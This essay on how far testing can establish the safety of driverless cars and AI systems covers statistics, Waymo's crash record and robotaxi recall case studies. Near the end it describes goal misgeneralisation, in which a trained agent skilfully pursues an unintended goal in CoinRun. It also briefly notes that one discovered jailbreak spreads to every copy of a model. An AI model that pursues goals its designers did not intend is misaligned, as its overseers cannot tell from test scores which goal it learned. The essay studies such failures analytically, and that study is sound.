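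According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, software reliability specialists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini also accepted in 1993 that testing could not confirm ultra-high dependability. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood described the levels of dependability that one can claim with scientific justification as "relatively modest".

A short calculation shows how modest they are, and what other evidence can add. Take an assessor who begins by treating every failure rate as equally plausible. After *t* hours without a failure, the assessor should put the chance of another *s* hours without one at

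*t*/(*t* + *s*).

The system therefore has a 50% chance of running without failure for as long again as it already has. After 10,000 hours without failure, its chance of running another billion hours without one is about 1 in 100,000.

Prior evidence, such as the record of a similar system or the quality of the design work, can count as *b* extra failure-free hours, which makes the chance (*b* + *t*)/(*b* + *t* + *s*). For an even chance of surviving a billion hours, *b* and *t* must add up to a billion. The 10,000 hours of testing supply one part in 100,000 of that total, and prior evidence has to supply the rest. Someone who claims such reliability after a short test must therefore have been almost as confident before it.

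Prior evidence helps most when it concerns the absence of a fault. Suppose a mathematical proof makes engineers 90% sure that the simple braking monitor in a driverless car has no dangerous fault. If the only fault they fear would cause a failure about once in 1,000 hours, then 5,000 hours of testing without a failure reduce the remaining doubt from 10% to less than 0.1%. If it would cause a failure once in a million hours, the same test leaves the doubt at about 10%. Testing is good at finding frequent faults, and a proof can also rule out rare ones if the specification is right. A NASA web page that Butler maintained recommends formal methods for life-critical systems on these grounds.

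### Hazards that nobody has met yet

The rule of three treats all failures alike, but engineers also want to know how much danger remains after they fix the failures they find. Suppose a car can meet 1,000 kinds of hazard, and each kind arises on average once in 100 million miles, so that the car meets a hazard of some kind about once in 100,000 miles. In ten million miles of testing, the chance of meeting a given kind at least once is 1 − e<sup>−0.1</sup>, or about 9.5%, so testers should expect to meet about 95 of the 1,000 kinds.

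| Miles driven | Kinds met | Kinds not yet met | How often one of the unmet kinds arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,000 | Once in 100,000 miles |
| 10 million | 95 | 905 | Once in 110,000 miles |
| 100 million | 632 | 368 | Once in 272,000 miles |
| 300 million | 950 | 50 | Once in 2 million miles |

Even if the engineers fixed all 95 kinds perfectly after ten million miles, the car would meet a hazard almost as often as before. This example puts figures on Koopman and Widen's worry about a very large number of extremely rare hazards. It also shows how a trend can mislead, since each repair succeeds but the overall rate of hazards hardly changes.

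How much testing helps depends heavily on how many kinds of failure there are and how rare each one is. If there are ten kinds and each arises once in a million miles, some failure again occurs about once in 100,000 miles, and ten million miles of testing would almost certainly find all ten kinds. The total rate is the same with 10,000 kinds that each arise once in a billion miles, but even 300 million miles of testing would find only about a quarter of them, and the rest together would still cause a failure about once in 135,000 miles.

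Engineers don't know beforehand which of these worlds they are in, but they can learn something from how often the hazards they find repeat. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If a hazard arises at a rate of *r* per mile, then over *T* miles

chance of not meeting it = e<sup>−*rT*</sup>

chance of meeting it exactly once = *rT* × e<sup>−*rT*</sup>.

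Multiplying the first line by *r* and summing over all hazards gives the combined rate of those not yet met. Summing the second line gives the expected number met exactly once, which is *T* times the first sum whatever the individual rates are. Engineers can therefore estimate the combined rate of unmet hazards by dividing the number met exactly once by the miles driven.

In the example, ten million miles should produce about 100 events. About 90 kinds turn up once, and about five turn up more than once. The Good-Turing estimate for new kinds of event is therefore 90 in ten million miles, or one in about 110,000 miles, which agrees with the table. The next event has about a 90% chance of being a new kind. In the world with ten common hazards, each would turn up about ten times, almost none would turn up only once, and the engineers could be fairly confident that little remained undiscovered.

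However, the estimate depends on how well the events are sorted. Waymo divides its crashes into 11 types, such as "pedestrian" and "single vehicle". Through June 2026, each of its nine groups for injury crashes contained at least two crashes. A Good-Turing estimate from these groups would be zero, but only because the groups are so broad. A useful count would distinguish a pedestrian who steps out from behind a bus from one who is lying in the road. It would also need to include near misses, because a company cannot wait for a crash of every kind. The resulting estimate would show how often new hazards arise, but not how severe they are.

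Engineers can use simulation to see more rare events. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *TeraSim*, describe a traffic simulator that first reproduces ordinary driving and then adjusts how often other road users do something dangerous, such as failing to give way. If the simulator makes such behaviour a thousand times more common, engineers can avoid distorting the crash rate by counting each resulting crash as one-thousandth of a crash. Sun, Yan and colleagues claim that their method estimates crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than driving in which dangerous behaviour occurs at its natural frequency.

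If simulation makes testing 10,000 times faster, 27,500 simulated miles could replace 275 million. But someone has to specify what triggers each hazard, what the road user then does and how likely it is. The simulator can combine these in ways nobody planned, so it can test combinations that nobody listed. It can't produce a kind of hazard that is missing from its model of traffic.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

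Waymo has by far the best-documented record of any autonomous machine on public roads. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with what human drivers would have had over the same distance:

| Outcome | Reduction | Crashes avoided, by Waymo's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 95% | 55 |
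| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 82% | 357 |
| Any reported injury | 82% | 841 |

The first row implies about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. That difference is too large to be due to chance, even with so few crashes. If the human figure is right, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 85% to 99%. Results for single cities are less certain. Waymo lists a 100% reduction for Atlanta, but human drivers would be expected to have only about two serious crashes over the same distance, with a 15% chance of having none.

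#### The human benchmark

Waymo builds its human-driver benchmark from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles on surface streets. Since crowded districts have more crashes, it gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It adjusts the injury crash rate for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. It does not adjust the rates for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably favours the human drivers.

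The comparison is still imperfect because Waymo cannot use the mileage data to adjust for time of day, and crash rates are higher late at night. The human drivers include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so the benchmark is actual driving rather than good driving. If Waymo cannot obtain the police report on a severe crash before publication, it marks the case as "unknown" in the serious-injury category.

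Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed papers. The largest study covered 56.7 million miles and appeared in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports that the study divided crashes into 11 types and found the largest reduction at intersections. Peer reviewers can check a method, but they did not collect the data, so independent analyses matter too.

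#### Independent analyses

The most thorough of these comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. For *Rise of the machines*, a preprint, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They thought this possible in only 22% of cases, because companies have also had to report very minor contacts.

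For Waymo's driverless cars, 64 such crashes remained over about 50 million miles to December 2024. The rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers (confidence interval 60% to 75%), and the rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher, based on only two crashes.

The estimated reduction in injury crashes depends heavily on the human benchmark. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate in San Francisco at 1.27 vehicles in injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 6.71. Waymo's figure is higher partly because Waymo adjusts for unreported crashes and gives extra weight to busy districts, whereas Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area. Comparing Waymo's own rate of 0.67 with the lower human figure cuts the estimated reduction from 90% to 47%. That comparison understates Waymo's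 advantage, because Waymo's count includes injuries that people would not normally report, but it still shows a lower rate for Waymo than for human drivers.

Empty cars explain part of the difference in injuries but cannot explain the lower number of crashes. Teoh and colleagues found nobody aboard in 31 of the 64 crashes. Jang studied how severe crashes were, not how often they happened, and included driverless cars from all companies. People were hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and in 66% of comparable crashes with human drivers, but the driverless figure rose to 44% when the car had passengers. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the gap in severity.

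Insurance claims support the same conclusion. In a study with Waymo, the insurer Swiss Re counted nine property damage claims and two injury claims over 25.3 million miles. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, gives these as reductions of 88% and 92% compared with human-driven cars. The reductions were still 86% and 90% compared with newer human-driven cars, so modern safety equipment does not explain the result.

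None of this applies to other companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared crash rates in San Francisco and found Waymo below the human benchmark and Cruise well above it, though each had driven only about a million miles or less. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that American companies must report crashes but not miles driven. Only Waymo publishes enough mileage data for others to calculate its crash rate.

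### How much the record supports on deaths

Waymo has now driven almost exactly as many miles as Kalra and Paddock asked for, but their test also requires that nobody has died. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in the 50 million miles they studied. Human drivers on the same kinds of road were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so they would average about one over that distance and would have none a third of the time. The absence of fatal crashes in the study is therefore weak evidence about deaths.

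Waymo counts deaths as part of the serious-injury category for the full 271 million miles and does not report them separately. If there were no deaths, the 95% upper bound on the death rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, about the national rate for human drivers in 2013. One death would raise the bound to 1.7, and two would raise it to 2.3. The national rate is also not directly comparable, because it includes freeways, lorries and motorcycles. At the urban rate from Teoh and colleagues, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over the same distance. Zero or one fatal crash would be a statistically significant improvement on that rate, while two would fall just short of significance. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant finding on deaths.

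There is good indirect evidence that Waymo's cars reduce deaths. Most things that reduce serious injuries also reduce deaths, and Waymo's reduction in serious injuries is very large. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But human drivers had caused all these crashes, so the simulation could not reveal new kinds of fatal failure unique to driverless cars, which are what critics of incomplete lists worry about.

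### From past miles to future ones

All these calculations assume that the next mile will be like the earlier ones, but Waymo keeps changing the places its cars drive, the roads they use and the software that drives them.

Waymo had driven 89% of its miles in and around Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. Jang, who studies how to price insurance for such cars, argues that a new city does not have the same distribution of risk as the cities where the cars have already driven. When a city has little data, insurers estimate its risk with a weighted average of its own record and the whole portfolio's. The weight on the city's own record is called its credibility. Using 648 crashes in four cities, Jang found credibilities of only 0.12 to 0.46. A city with no record has a credibility of zero, so its estimate comes entirely from other cities. Jang proposes giving the most weight to the cities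 with the most similar roads and traffic, but detecting whether this improves the predictions would take about a dozen cities.

Freeways differ from city streets in speed as well as surroundings. With the delay and braking assumed earlier for the simple monitor, a car needs 26 metres to stop from 15 metres per second, but 85 metres from 29 metres per second (about 65 miles per hour). Stopping in the lane is a tolerable fallback on a quiet street but far more dangerous on a freeway. Waymo has only limited freeway mileage and does not yet publish a freeway comparison, so its 95% figure does not apply to freeway driving.

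Each software release is also, as Jang puts it, a discontinuous change in the risk. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases because each release alone would have too few. If a release drove 4 million miles a week for eight weeks without a death, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 9.4 deaths per 100 million miles, more than eight times the human rate. There are good reasons to expect similar performance from each release, since most of the software stays the same and Waymo tests each candidate before using it, but these are prior evidence rather than evidence from miles the release has driven.

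The calculation also fails for events that affect the whole fleet at once. Kalra and Paddock mentioned cyberattacks as a possible source of new crashes, and a faulty map update or the loss of the phone network could also affect every car in a city within minutes. For such events, the number of trials depends on how long the fleet has been in service. Adding cars would make a failure worse without adding trials. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020. Even if it had never had a fleet-wide failure, those six years would show only that such failures happen less than about once every two years.

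### Why general-purpose AI has no equivalent of the mile

The mile is a useful unit of exposure for cars because it is easy to count, roughly measures how much opportunity a car has had to crash, and is also used to record human drivers' crash rates. People who assess general-purpose AI have not agreed on a comparable unit. They could count requests, words of output, completed tasks or hours of work, but each would give a different failure rate. Moving a meeting and spending a day rewriting a payment system would each count as one completed task for an AI agent. If a company's customers switched from tasks like moving meetings to tasks like rewriting payment systems, its failures per task might rise sharply even though the model was the same.

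Miles of driving differ too, but Waymo can adjust for busy streets because governments record where people drive and crash. No public agency keeps similar records of how often people rewrite payment systems and how often they damage them in the process. Agents' failures are also harder to count than crashes, which happen at a known time and place and usually leave visible evidence. A security hole in an agent's code may go unnoticed for years, and a user who acts on bad medical advice may never connect the harm with the conversation.

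Some users also try to make a model fail. If a model gives no weapon instructions in a million ordinary conversations, an assessor still learns little about what one determined person could extract. Once that person finds a method, others can use it on every copy of the model, much as one bad update can reach a whole fleet of cars. Counting conversations as independent trials would therefore make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

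A narrow use can have a sensible unit to count, such as letters for the hospital that summarises patients' letters. If its doctors found no missing allergy in 3,000 representative summaries, the rule of three would put the rate of such omissions below one in 1,000. At 100,000 letters a year, there could still be up to 100 omissions, and the hospital would have to start counting again if the supplier changed the model.

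## Had the designers of driverless cars foreseen the situations in which they failed?

To find out whether engineers had foreseen the situation in which a car failed, one has to look at individual failures, because a crash rate combines failures of every kind. In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect in its cars must file a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency. For a robotaxi, a recall usually means a software update. Companies write these reports themselves and may play down their own mistakes, but the reports usually explain what the software did, so readers can compare the failure with what the designers had planned for.

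### A pedestrian away from a crossing

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was travelling at about 44 mph, so it was still more than 100 metres away. With the delay and braking assumed earlier for the simple monitor, the car could have stopped in about 42 metres.

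Herzberg was not at a marked crossing, and the NTSB found that Uber's design did not account for pedestrians who cross elsewhere. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it did not predict that she would walk into the car's path. It identified the danger only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber's engineers had added a one-second delay before any emergency response, to avoid braking for false alarms, and had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking. The safety operator in the driver's seat was looking at her phone.

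Of all the cases here, this one comes closest to a missing entry on a list, although Uber's engineers, like anyone who has driven through a town, had presumably seen people cross away from crossings. In Marron and colleagues' sense of the word, the pedestrian was unexpected for the software rather than for the people who wrote it. The delay and the disabled brakes were deliberate choices about dangers the engineers had considered. An extra entry for pedestrians would have helped, as would making the car brake for any solid object moving into its lane.

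### A car that pulled over after a collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Then it set off again to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise explained in its recall report that the software had mistaken the impact for a side collision. The car was supposed to leave the traffic lane after a side collision, but it should have stayed still because a person was underneath it. Cruise's designers had therefore foreseen collisions and planned different responses to different kinds. Pulling over is usually a sensible fallback, since a car that stops in its lane may block an ambulance, but here it added to the victim's injuries.

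Cruise estimated that, without a software change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles, and it recalled 950 cars. Investigators it hired concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed some kind of impact and not have driven on without checking. By then, California had suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

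### Seven thousand dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo had planned for dark traffic signals, which its cars treat as four-way stops. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But a car could also send a remote worker a request to confirm its choice. So many requests came in at once that a backlog built up, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

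Backlogs grow quickly once requests arrive faster than the staff can answer them. If the staff can answer 20 requests a minute and 15 arrive, the cars wait only briefly. If 25 arrive each minute, the queue grows by five a minute, so after an hour 300 cars are waiting and the last in line will wait 15 minutes. Stationary cars also block others, which may then need help themselves.

Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Mayor Daniel Lurie said he heard that some were blocking emergency vehicles and called Waymo's chief executive to have them taken off the road. The company suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next afternoon.

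Waymo wrote that it had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution in the early days of its fleet, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. Its engineers had anticipated dark traffic signals and provided a fallback for cars that were unsure, but the fallback relied on few cars being unsure at once. As with the diesel generators at a reactor, a single cause defeated a protection that could have handled separate failures.

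Outside experts thought Waymo could have foreseen this. "This is not an edge case," the robotics researcher Missy Cummings told Axios, because California often loses power. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, calls the conditions "unusual – but still foreseeable" in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. He and a colleague, Matthew Wansley, had called for emergency plans that cover lost communications and overwhelmed remote assistants. Smith also points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the company's systems treat each car separately.

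Smith has long wanted a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition. He says a car that simply pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not arguably belongs in a lower category of automation, in which a person must be ready to help. Waymo is instead giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights are out. That should shorten the queue, but fewer of the cars' decisions will get a second check.

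### Stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's cars often stopped but then drove on too early. According to Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company had also designed its cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, including buses. While a car waited, its software could classify it as blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle, and move it to clear the road.

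Both features had been in the software for some time without causing this problem. The problem appeared with a release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Waymo linked 12 citations to the behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November. It updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November and reported no collisions.

The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 cases of Waymo's cars passing its buses. In one, a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). The district asked Waymo to stay off the roads while children travelled to and from school. Tanya Topka, who runs NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask Waymo whether it would comply and whether it had a fix. Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña,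 said that the November updates had made the cars better than human drivers at this task. But the district's list includes at least five violations after Waymo had told it about a fix, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*.

A year later, in November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters story, reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy. But the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, and the cars have driven through roughly ten school months since. Even if the fix had cut the rate of violations by three-quarters, more would have occurred after it than before (10 × 0.25 = 2.5, against 2). The timing therefore shows that the fix did not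 end the violations, but not how much it reduced them.

Some of the later violations may also have a different cause. Waymo's recall covered cars that had stopped or were stopping and then went on. NHTSA's request for information covered any car that passed a bus while children were getting on or off, while the bus was preparing to load or finishing, or while the stop arm was out, which would include cars that never slowed down.

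### A flooded road and a hidden officer

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), it detected water that might be too deep to cross and drove on at reduced speed. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026) places the incident in San Antonio, Texas. Marron and colleagues recommend that a machine slow down when it cannot understand what is happening, and this car did roughly that. But a car can lose control in deep water even at low speed, so the safe response was to stop.

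The same day, Waymo narrowed its cars' operational design domain. It used weather controls and map changes to keep them off fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding, while its engineers worked on a permanent fix. This was evidently not enough, and in May the company paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Avoiding floods requires accurately predicting where they will be, and water can collect in places that neither the map nor the weather service has marked.

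On 8 May, a Waymo car came to a junction where police officers were directing traffic by hand. *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), an article on the car-news site AutoSpies, summarises the company's account of what followed. The car stopped when an officer signalled it to, but passing traffic then briefly hid the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

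The car had followed the instruction only while it could see the person who gave it. A human driver would normally assume that an officer's order to stop still applies when a passing lorry blocks the view. Waymo's designers had provided for officers and certainly for blocked views, which are among the most common problems in driving, but apparently not for an instruction that remains in force while the officer is hidden. Waymo finished installing a correction on 6 November and filed a recall, number 26E087, on 19 November.

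Leveson's method of hazard analysis might have found both this problem and the one with school buses, though this is hindsight, as it was with Three Mile Island. For each command, an analyst asks whether ending it too soon would be dangerous. Asking this about the command "stay still" leads quite directly to the case of a car that sets off while the bus is still loading or while the officer is out of sight.

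### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. Roadworks have since caused it the most trouble, and no designer of a driverless car could have overlooked that hazard. In 2024, Koopman and Widen published the example of a lane that looks open but is only for construction vehicles, which is very close to what happened.

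According to Waymo's chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one car on 11 April 2026 and five more on 19 April drove past signs marking a closed ramp in Phoenix and entered construction zones planned in advance. The software had not recognised the signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures and response to them.

On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. This time Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. A passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS News that during a ride through a construction zone that month, he saw signs, lights and police in the distance and then felt the car speed up.

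Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 cars. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and made more remote help available. It began returning to freeways on 25 June, and all its driverless cars had the new software by 29 June. In September it extended freeway service to Austin.

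The entries resumed on 5 November, when three cars drove into a closed construction area on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in this manoeuvre, called a traffic break, police cars with flashing lights weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass, which gives crews ahead time to clear debris or an accident. Hogan had never heard of a traffic break before encountering one, but slowed down and stayed behind the police.

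Waymo narrowed the scope of its freeway driving on 6 November. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the company counted eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and that date, and three more on 9 November. Two days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. An Associated Press report in The Straits Times, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, quotes the department as saying that the cars "pose an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped using freeways in other states too.

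On 19 November, Waymo filed recall 26E086, which covers all 4,488 of its driverless cars. It said none of the incidents had caused a collision or an injury. At the end of the month, Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime.

Waymo had therefore encountered the problem in Phoenix and again near San Francisco, described it to the regulator and written software for it, but its cars still drove into closed lanes. Thirteen such entries came before the June software, and at least 11 incidents came after it. Outsiders can't convert these counts into rates because Waymo doesn't publish enough about its freeway mileage. Still, the sequence suggests that adding a missing situation to the engineers' list doesn't necessarily close the gap.

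### Sorting the failures

These cases might reflect something peculiar to Waymo, so it helps to consider the Uber and Cruise cases described earlier as well. Cruise also operated the robotaxis that blocked a San Francisco street for a couple of hours in June 2022.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, has had similar trouble. In April 2025 one of its cars in Las Vegas detected another car approaching from the side of the road, wrongly predicted its movement and collided with it. The next month an electric scooter ran into a Zoox car in San Francisco, and the rider fell beside it. The car began moving again to finish its turn but did not touch the rider a second time. Zoox issued a recall after each incident.

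The table sorts the cases by what seems to have gone wrong first.

| Type of failure | Cases |
|---|---|
| The designers had not listed this kind of situation | Uber: a pedestrian away from a crossing |
| They had listed it, but the software did not recognise it | Waymo: ramp closures in Phoenix |
| The software recognised it, but the car responded wrongly | Waymo: school buses; the flooded road; cones near San Francisco. Zoox: the car in Las Vegas |
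| They had listed each condition, but not the combination | Waymo: the blackout; the hidden officer. Zoox: the fallen scooter rider |
| The fallback itself did harm | Cruise: the dragged pedestrian; the blocked street |

In the largest group, four of the 11 cases, the software recognised the situation but the car handled it wrongly. This group might not really be the largest, because two of its cases could belong elsewhere. The school bus case could equally go in the row for combinations, because two reasonable rules conflicted when the car had to wait for the same vehicle it was not supposed to obstruct. Waymo's explanation does not make clear whether its cars near San Francisco recognised the construction zone. Three of the four cases are also Waymo's, while the five cases from other companies are spread across four rows.

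A much firmer result is that the designers had already provided for the main elements of the situation in ten of the 11 cases, including four of the five from other companies. The exception was a pedestrian crossing a road, which is an ordinary event.

Any event can look foreseen if the list of foreseen events is worded broadly enough, but these judgements rest mostly on what the companies had built. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, to wait for school buses and to detect deep water, so its engineers had listed those situations in some detail.

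A more serious problem is that the sample probably over-represents common situations. A company issues a recall when it can describe a defect, and it finds defects most easily when the same thing happens repeatedly. A bizarre event that happens once may lead to no recall. Smith mentions that a Waymo car failed to detect a stowaway in its trunk, which is a better candidate for an unlisted situation than anything in the table. The 11 cases show that driverless cars often fail in situations their designers had listed, but they can't show what share of all failures happen in such situations.

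The table also leaves out some recent incidents. Waymo has not published a cause for the autumn closures or the traffic break. In January 2026 one of its cars hit a child who ran out from behind a parked vehicle in Santa Monica. According to Waymo, the car braked from 17 mph to less than 6 and hit the child more gently than an attentive human driver would have. If the investigators agree, the car handled a foreseen event well and still hit the child. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* notes that NHTSA had opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin. It is too early to say what kind of failure, if any, is involved.

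The filings support only half of Hogan's view that robotaxis handle normal roads very well and struggle when something unexpected happens. Roadworks and school buses are ordinary sights, and Waymo's engineers expected both. But they had not worked out how the car should behave when a second condition changed what the first one required, as when a bus was also a priority vehicle or a lorry hid the officer. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's distinction between foreseen events and unforeseen contexts is still useful for these cases, though both can apply to the same failure, since the engineers had usually foreseen the event but not some detail of its context.

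A longer list of foreseen situations would have helped Uber. In most of the other cases, engineers would have needed to test how the situations already on the list interact, and to check that a fallback remains safe in the situations that trigger it. This is much more work than extending the list, because the number of combinations grows much faster than the list itself.

### Two ways of judging the same record

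Waymo's main reply is its overall crash record, which is far better than that of human drivers. *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company describes the November recalls as standard steps in its approach to safety. When Waymo recalled the cars that passed school buses, it noted that their sensors still worked fully and could detect a child in the road. Before deciding on that recall, its safety board had also looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally.

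This is a fair defence against the charge that the cars are dangerous on average, but it is weaker on freeways, where Waymo has published no comparison with human drivers. Hardly any of the failures described here would appear in a crash count. None of the 24 closed-lane incidents caused a collision, and neither did any of the 12 incidents that led to citations for passing buses. Workers behind a row of cones depend on drivers staying out of the lane, so a car that enters it removes that protection even if it hits no one.

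Regulators have judged the cars by particular kinds of behaviour rather than by their average performance. California's DMV imposed its ban without waiting for an injury, because the entries had recurred after an earlier restriction and after Waymo's corrections. This fits Koopman and Widen's definition of safety as a set of constraints. Waymo's cars can still drive on California's surface streets, and the company says its ride-hailing service provides more than half a million trips a week in total.

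According to CBS News' summary of the department's terms, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and "other roadway situations" before they can return to the freeways. The company is continuing its freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel. These tests can provide evidence about construction zones and emergency vehicles, but "other roadway situations" has no definite limit, and the department will have to decide how much of that category the tests can cover.

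## Do learned systems behave well in conditions unlike their training?

Waymo could meet California's open-ended requirement about "other roadway situations" without a complete list if its software reliably handled situations absent from its training data. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it encounters in use. Designers can often foresee such a shift, as when a car trained mostly on daytime data starts driving at night.

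A system's error rate can rise simply because the mix of conditions changes, even if the system itself does not. Suppose a pedestrian detector is right about 99% of daytime images and 80% of night images. If 5% of the test images were taken at night, its overall error rate in testing is 1.95%. If half the images it processes in service are taken at night, the rate rises to 10.5%, more than five times as high. Engineers can predict this rise because they have measured the detector in both conditions, but they have no such measurement for a condition that was absent from the tests.

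### The agent that ran past the coin

In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left end of a level, dodges monsters and collects a coin, which is normally at the right end. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained an AI agent on the normal game and then put the coin in random places. The agent still ran and jumped competently to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin.

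*CoinRun* (2023), a paper on the same problem, reports that its standard agent, trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right end, got the coin in 59.13% of levels when it was elsewhere. A program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and dropping right did almost as well, getting the coin in 55.50% of levels, because the coin is often on the way. The paper suggests that the difference of 3.63 percentage points may only reflect the agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

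Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skill in a new setting but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. On every training level, "collect the coin" and "go to the right end" earned the same reward, so nobody could tell from the agent's score which goal it had learned. Testing it on more levels of the same kind would not have revealed the difference.

Langosco and colleagues counted goal misgeneralisation separately from failures of capability, in which the agent died or got stuck. The distinction matters for safety because an agent that gets stuck usually does little damage, while one that keeps its skill can make a lot of progress towards the wrong goal.

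A small amount of variety in training can fix the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins placed anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level, and the agent then collected coins anywhere in the level. The designers did not have to show it every position, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes that learned systems can handle situations their designers did not list. But they had to know that the coin's position mattered, and a designer has to think of each such coincidence before varying it. In another example, Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and it went to that corner even when the cheese was somewhere else.

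Another approach in *CoinRun* lets the agent keep learning in the new levels, without any information about rewards there. This agent went back for a coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck. For a safety engineer, the drawback is that an agent that keeps learning after its tests may no longer behave as it did when it passed them.

### Detecting the unfamiliar

If training can't cover every condition, software might still detect an unfamiliar one and switch to a fallback, as the guards in runtime assurance do. Out-of-distribution detection scores how much each input differs from the training data and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but causes more false alarms.

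Suppose familiar images score 0 on average and unfamiliar ones score 2, and each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that 100 images in every million are unfamiliar.

| Threshold | Familiar images that raise an alarm | Unfamiliar images missed | Unfamiliar images caught per million | False alarms per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 84 | about 159,000 |
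| 1.64 | 5% | 36% | 64 | about 50,000 |
| 2.33 | 1% | 63% | 37 | about 10,000 |

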